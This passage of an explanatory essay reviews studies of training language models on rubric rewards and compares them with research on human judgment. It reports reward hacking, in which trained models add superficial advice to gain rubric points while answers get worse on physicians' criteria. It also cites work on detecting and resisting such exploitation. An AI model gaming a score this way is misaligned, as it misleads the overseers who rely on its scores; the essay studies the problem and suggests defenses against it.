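The researchers attribute the problem to adding up the item scores. An answer that misses an emergency loses a few points, which it can regain by including advice that nobody asked for. To test this, they edited the untrained model's answers. Adding superficial mentions of relevant items raised the score by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. They then trained the model again with other ways of combining the item scores.

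| Reward used in training | Physicians' criteria | Usual rubric score |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum of items | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same items in groups, where a group counts only if every item holds | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score from a judge who has read the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups, each with a failure that cancels it | 36.8 | 35.0 |

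Shorter answers barely helped. Changing how the judge combined the items recovered between a third and two-fifths of the loss, so adding up the items is probably part of the cause, and missing items may be another part. No version matched the untrained model on the physicians' criteria. Some decline may be acceptable in exchange for fuller answers, since the researchers describe the untrained model as cautious and say it failed most of the detailed requirements.

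The overall score did better here than the sum of the item scores, the reverse of what Meehl found. Dawes could let good grades make up for a poor test score because the students had not chosen their strengths to suit his formula, but a model trained on a list of criteria learns to satisfy the easiest ones first. A judge that sees the whole list can decide that no amount of extra advice makes up for a missed emergency. Model judges may also lose less accuracy through inconsistency than Goldberg's clinicians did, although the study did not measure that.

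The failure did not occur in every field. Two model judges compared answers from the trained and untrained models without a rubric. In medicine, one judge preferred the untrained model 66% of the time and the other 94%. In writing, both nearly always preferred the trained model. In science, one preferred the untrained model in 1% of pairs and the other in 90%, and this disagreement is a good reason not to treat model judges as a substitute for measuring outcomes.

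### Rubric training that improved the answers

Other experiments found that training on a rubric works better than training on one overall score. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on medical questions in several ways and tested it on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, a benchmark with rubrics written by physicians.

| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
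|---|---|
| One overall score | 23.9% |
| One overall score from a judge who also saw a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A benchmark that uses rubrics is a lenient test, because a rubric score also rose in the experiment where the physicians' criteria fell. Gunjal and colleagues have better evidence from GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions with known answers, where rubric training did up to 7% better, in relative terms, than training on one overall score. Their best method was a mixture in which the judge read the rubric and then gave one overall rating, which worked better than adding up the items.

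*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) reports that training on checklists improved results on all five benchmarks, while other sources of automatic feedback had mixed results. On a test of whether answers follow formatting instructions, training on checklists raised the average from 77.3 to 78.6, while training on ratings of four fixed attributes, such as helpfulness and honesty, lowered it to 74.6. Each instruction had its own checklist. If a program could check an item exactly, such as whether a text contained a certain word, the program's result counted as much as the judge's. The researchers added an item against off-topic material to every list after early versions of the model sometimes produced an overview instead of the answer.

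Goel and colleagues have the best evidence that rubric training can produce something people value apart from the rubric. Machine learning experts spent 225 hours on the study and preferred the trained model's research plans for 70% of goals. The researchers set a strict length limit because plans had grown much longer in early experiments. The experts did not carry out the plans, so some plans could have won by being more convincing rather than better.

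In several of these successes, the judge had evidence from outside the answer. Goel and colleagues drew each rubric from a published paper that the model writing the plan could not see. Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics worked better when they were written using a reference answer. In the reading experiment, the full story gave the reward model a way to tell a true argument from a merely plausible one. These methods restore part of the advantage Dawes had in taking his numbers from separate sources.

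A developer could also give each rater different evidence. One could check the citations against their sources, another could run the code, and a third could rate only the clarity of the prose. A smooth style then couldn't raise the score for the code, but it could still influence judgments of depth or tact, because the text is the only evidence for those. A fair test would be to train one model on scores from these separate raters and another on scores from a single judge with the same rubric, then compare both models on criteria kept out of training.

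Researchers are also trying to make rubrics harder to exploit. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, interpret exploitation as overfitting, in which a model fits one list of rubric items too closely. *Rubric Dropout* follows the same idea and leaves out random items at each training step, so that the list keeps changing. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing faulty rubrics before training starts. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, plant known biases in a judge to study when a model begins to exploit them.

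### What carries over from research on people

Dawes's view that experts contribute most by knowing what to look for still holds. *C2* (2026) gave two model judges no rubric, a good one or a poor one, and counted how often they chose the answer marked as better. Good rubrics raised accuracy from 50.3% to 58.5% for one judge and from 61.0% to 74.7% for the other. Poor ones lowered it to 39.6% and 49.3%. This difference is partly expected, because GPT-5 had graded the rubrics on how well they separated the better answer from the worse one. But it agrees with the results of Gunjal and colleagues, whose model did worse when they trained it with one general list for all questions.

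The sign of each rubric item matters as much as it did in Dawes's sums. In *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck*, one of the two methods tested still trained reasonably well when the researchers made the rubrics ambiguous or removed half of the items, but both methods did much worse when the researchers reversed the items' meaning.

Averaging still reduces noise. The checklist work used the mean of 25 scores from the judge for each item. Any bias the judge has toward a certain style remains after averaging, and training can exploit it more easily when there is less noise.

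The research on hiring applies most directly when the pool is fixed. A company that picks the best of ten drafts, or compares existing models, is in much the same position as a committee with ten applicants, but only if the models haven't been trained on the score the company uses. The company can protect its comparison by keeping one list of criteria out of training, as the researchers did with the physicians' criteria. Without that list, the medical model's decline would have looked like an improvement.
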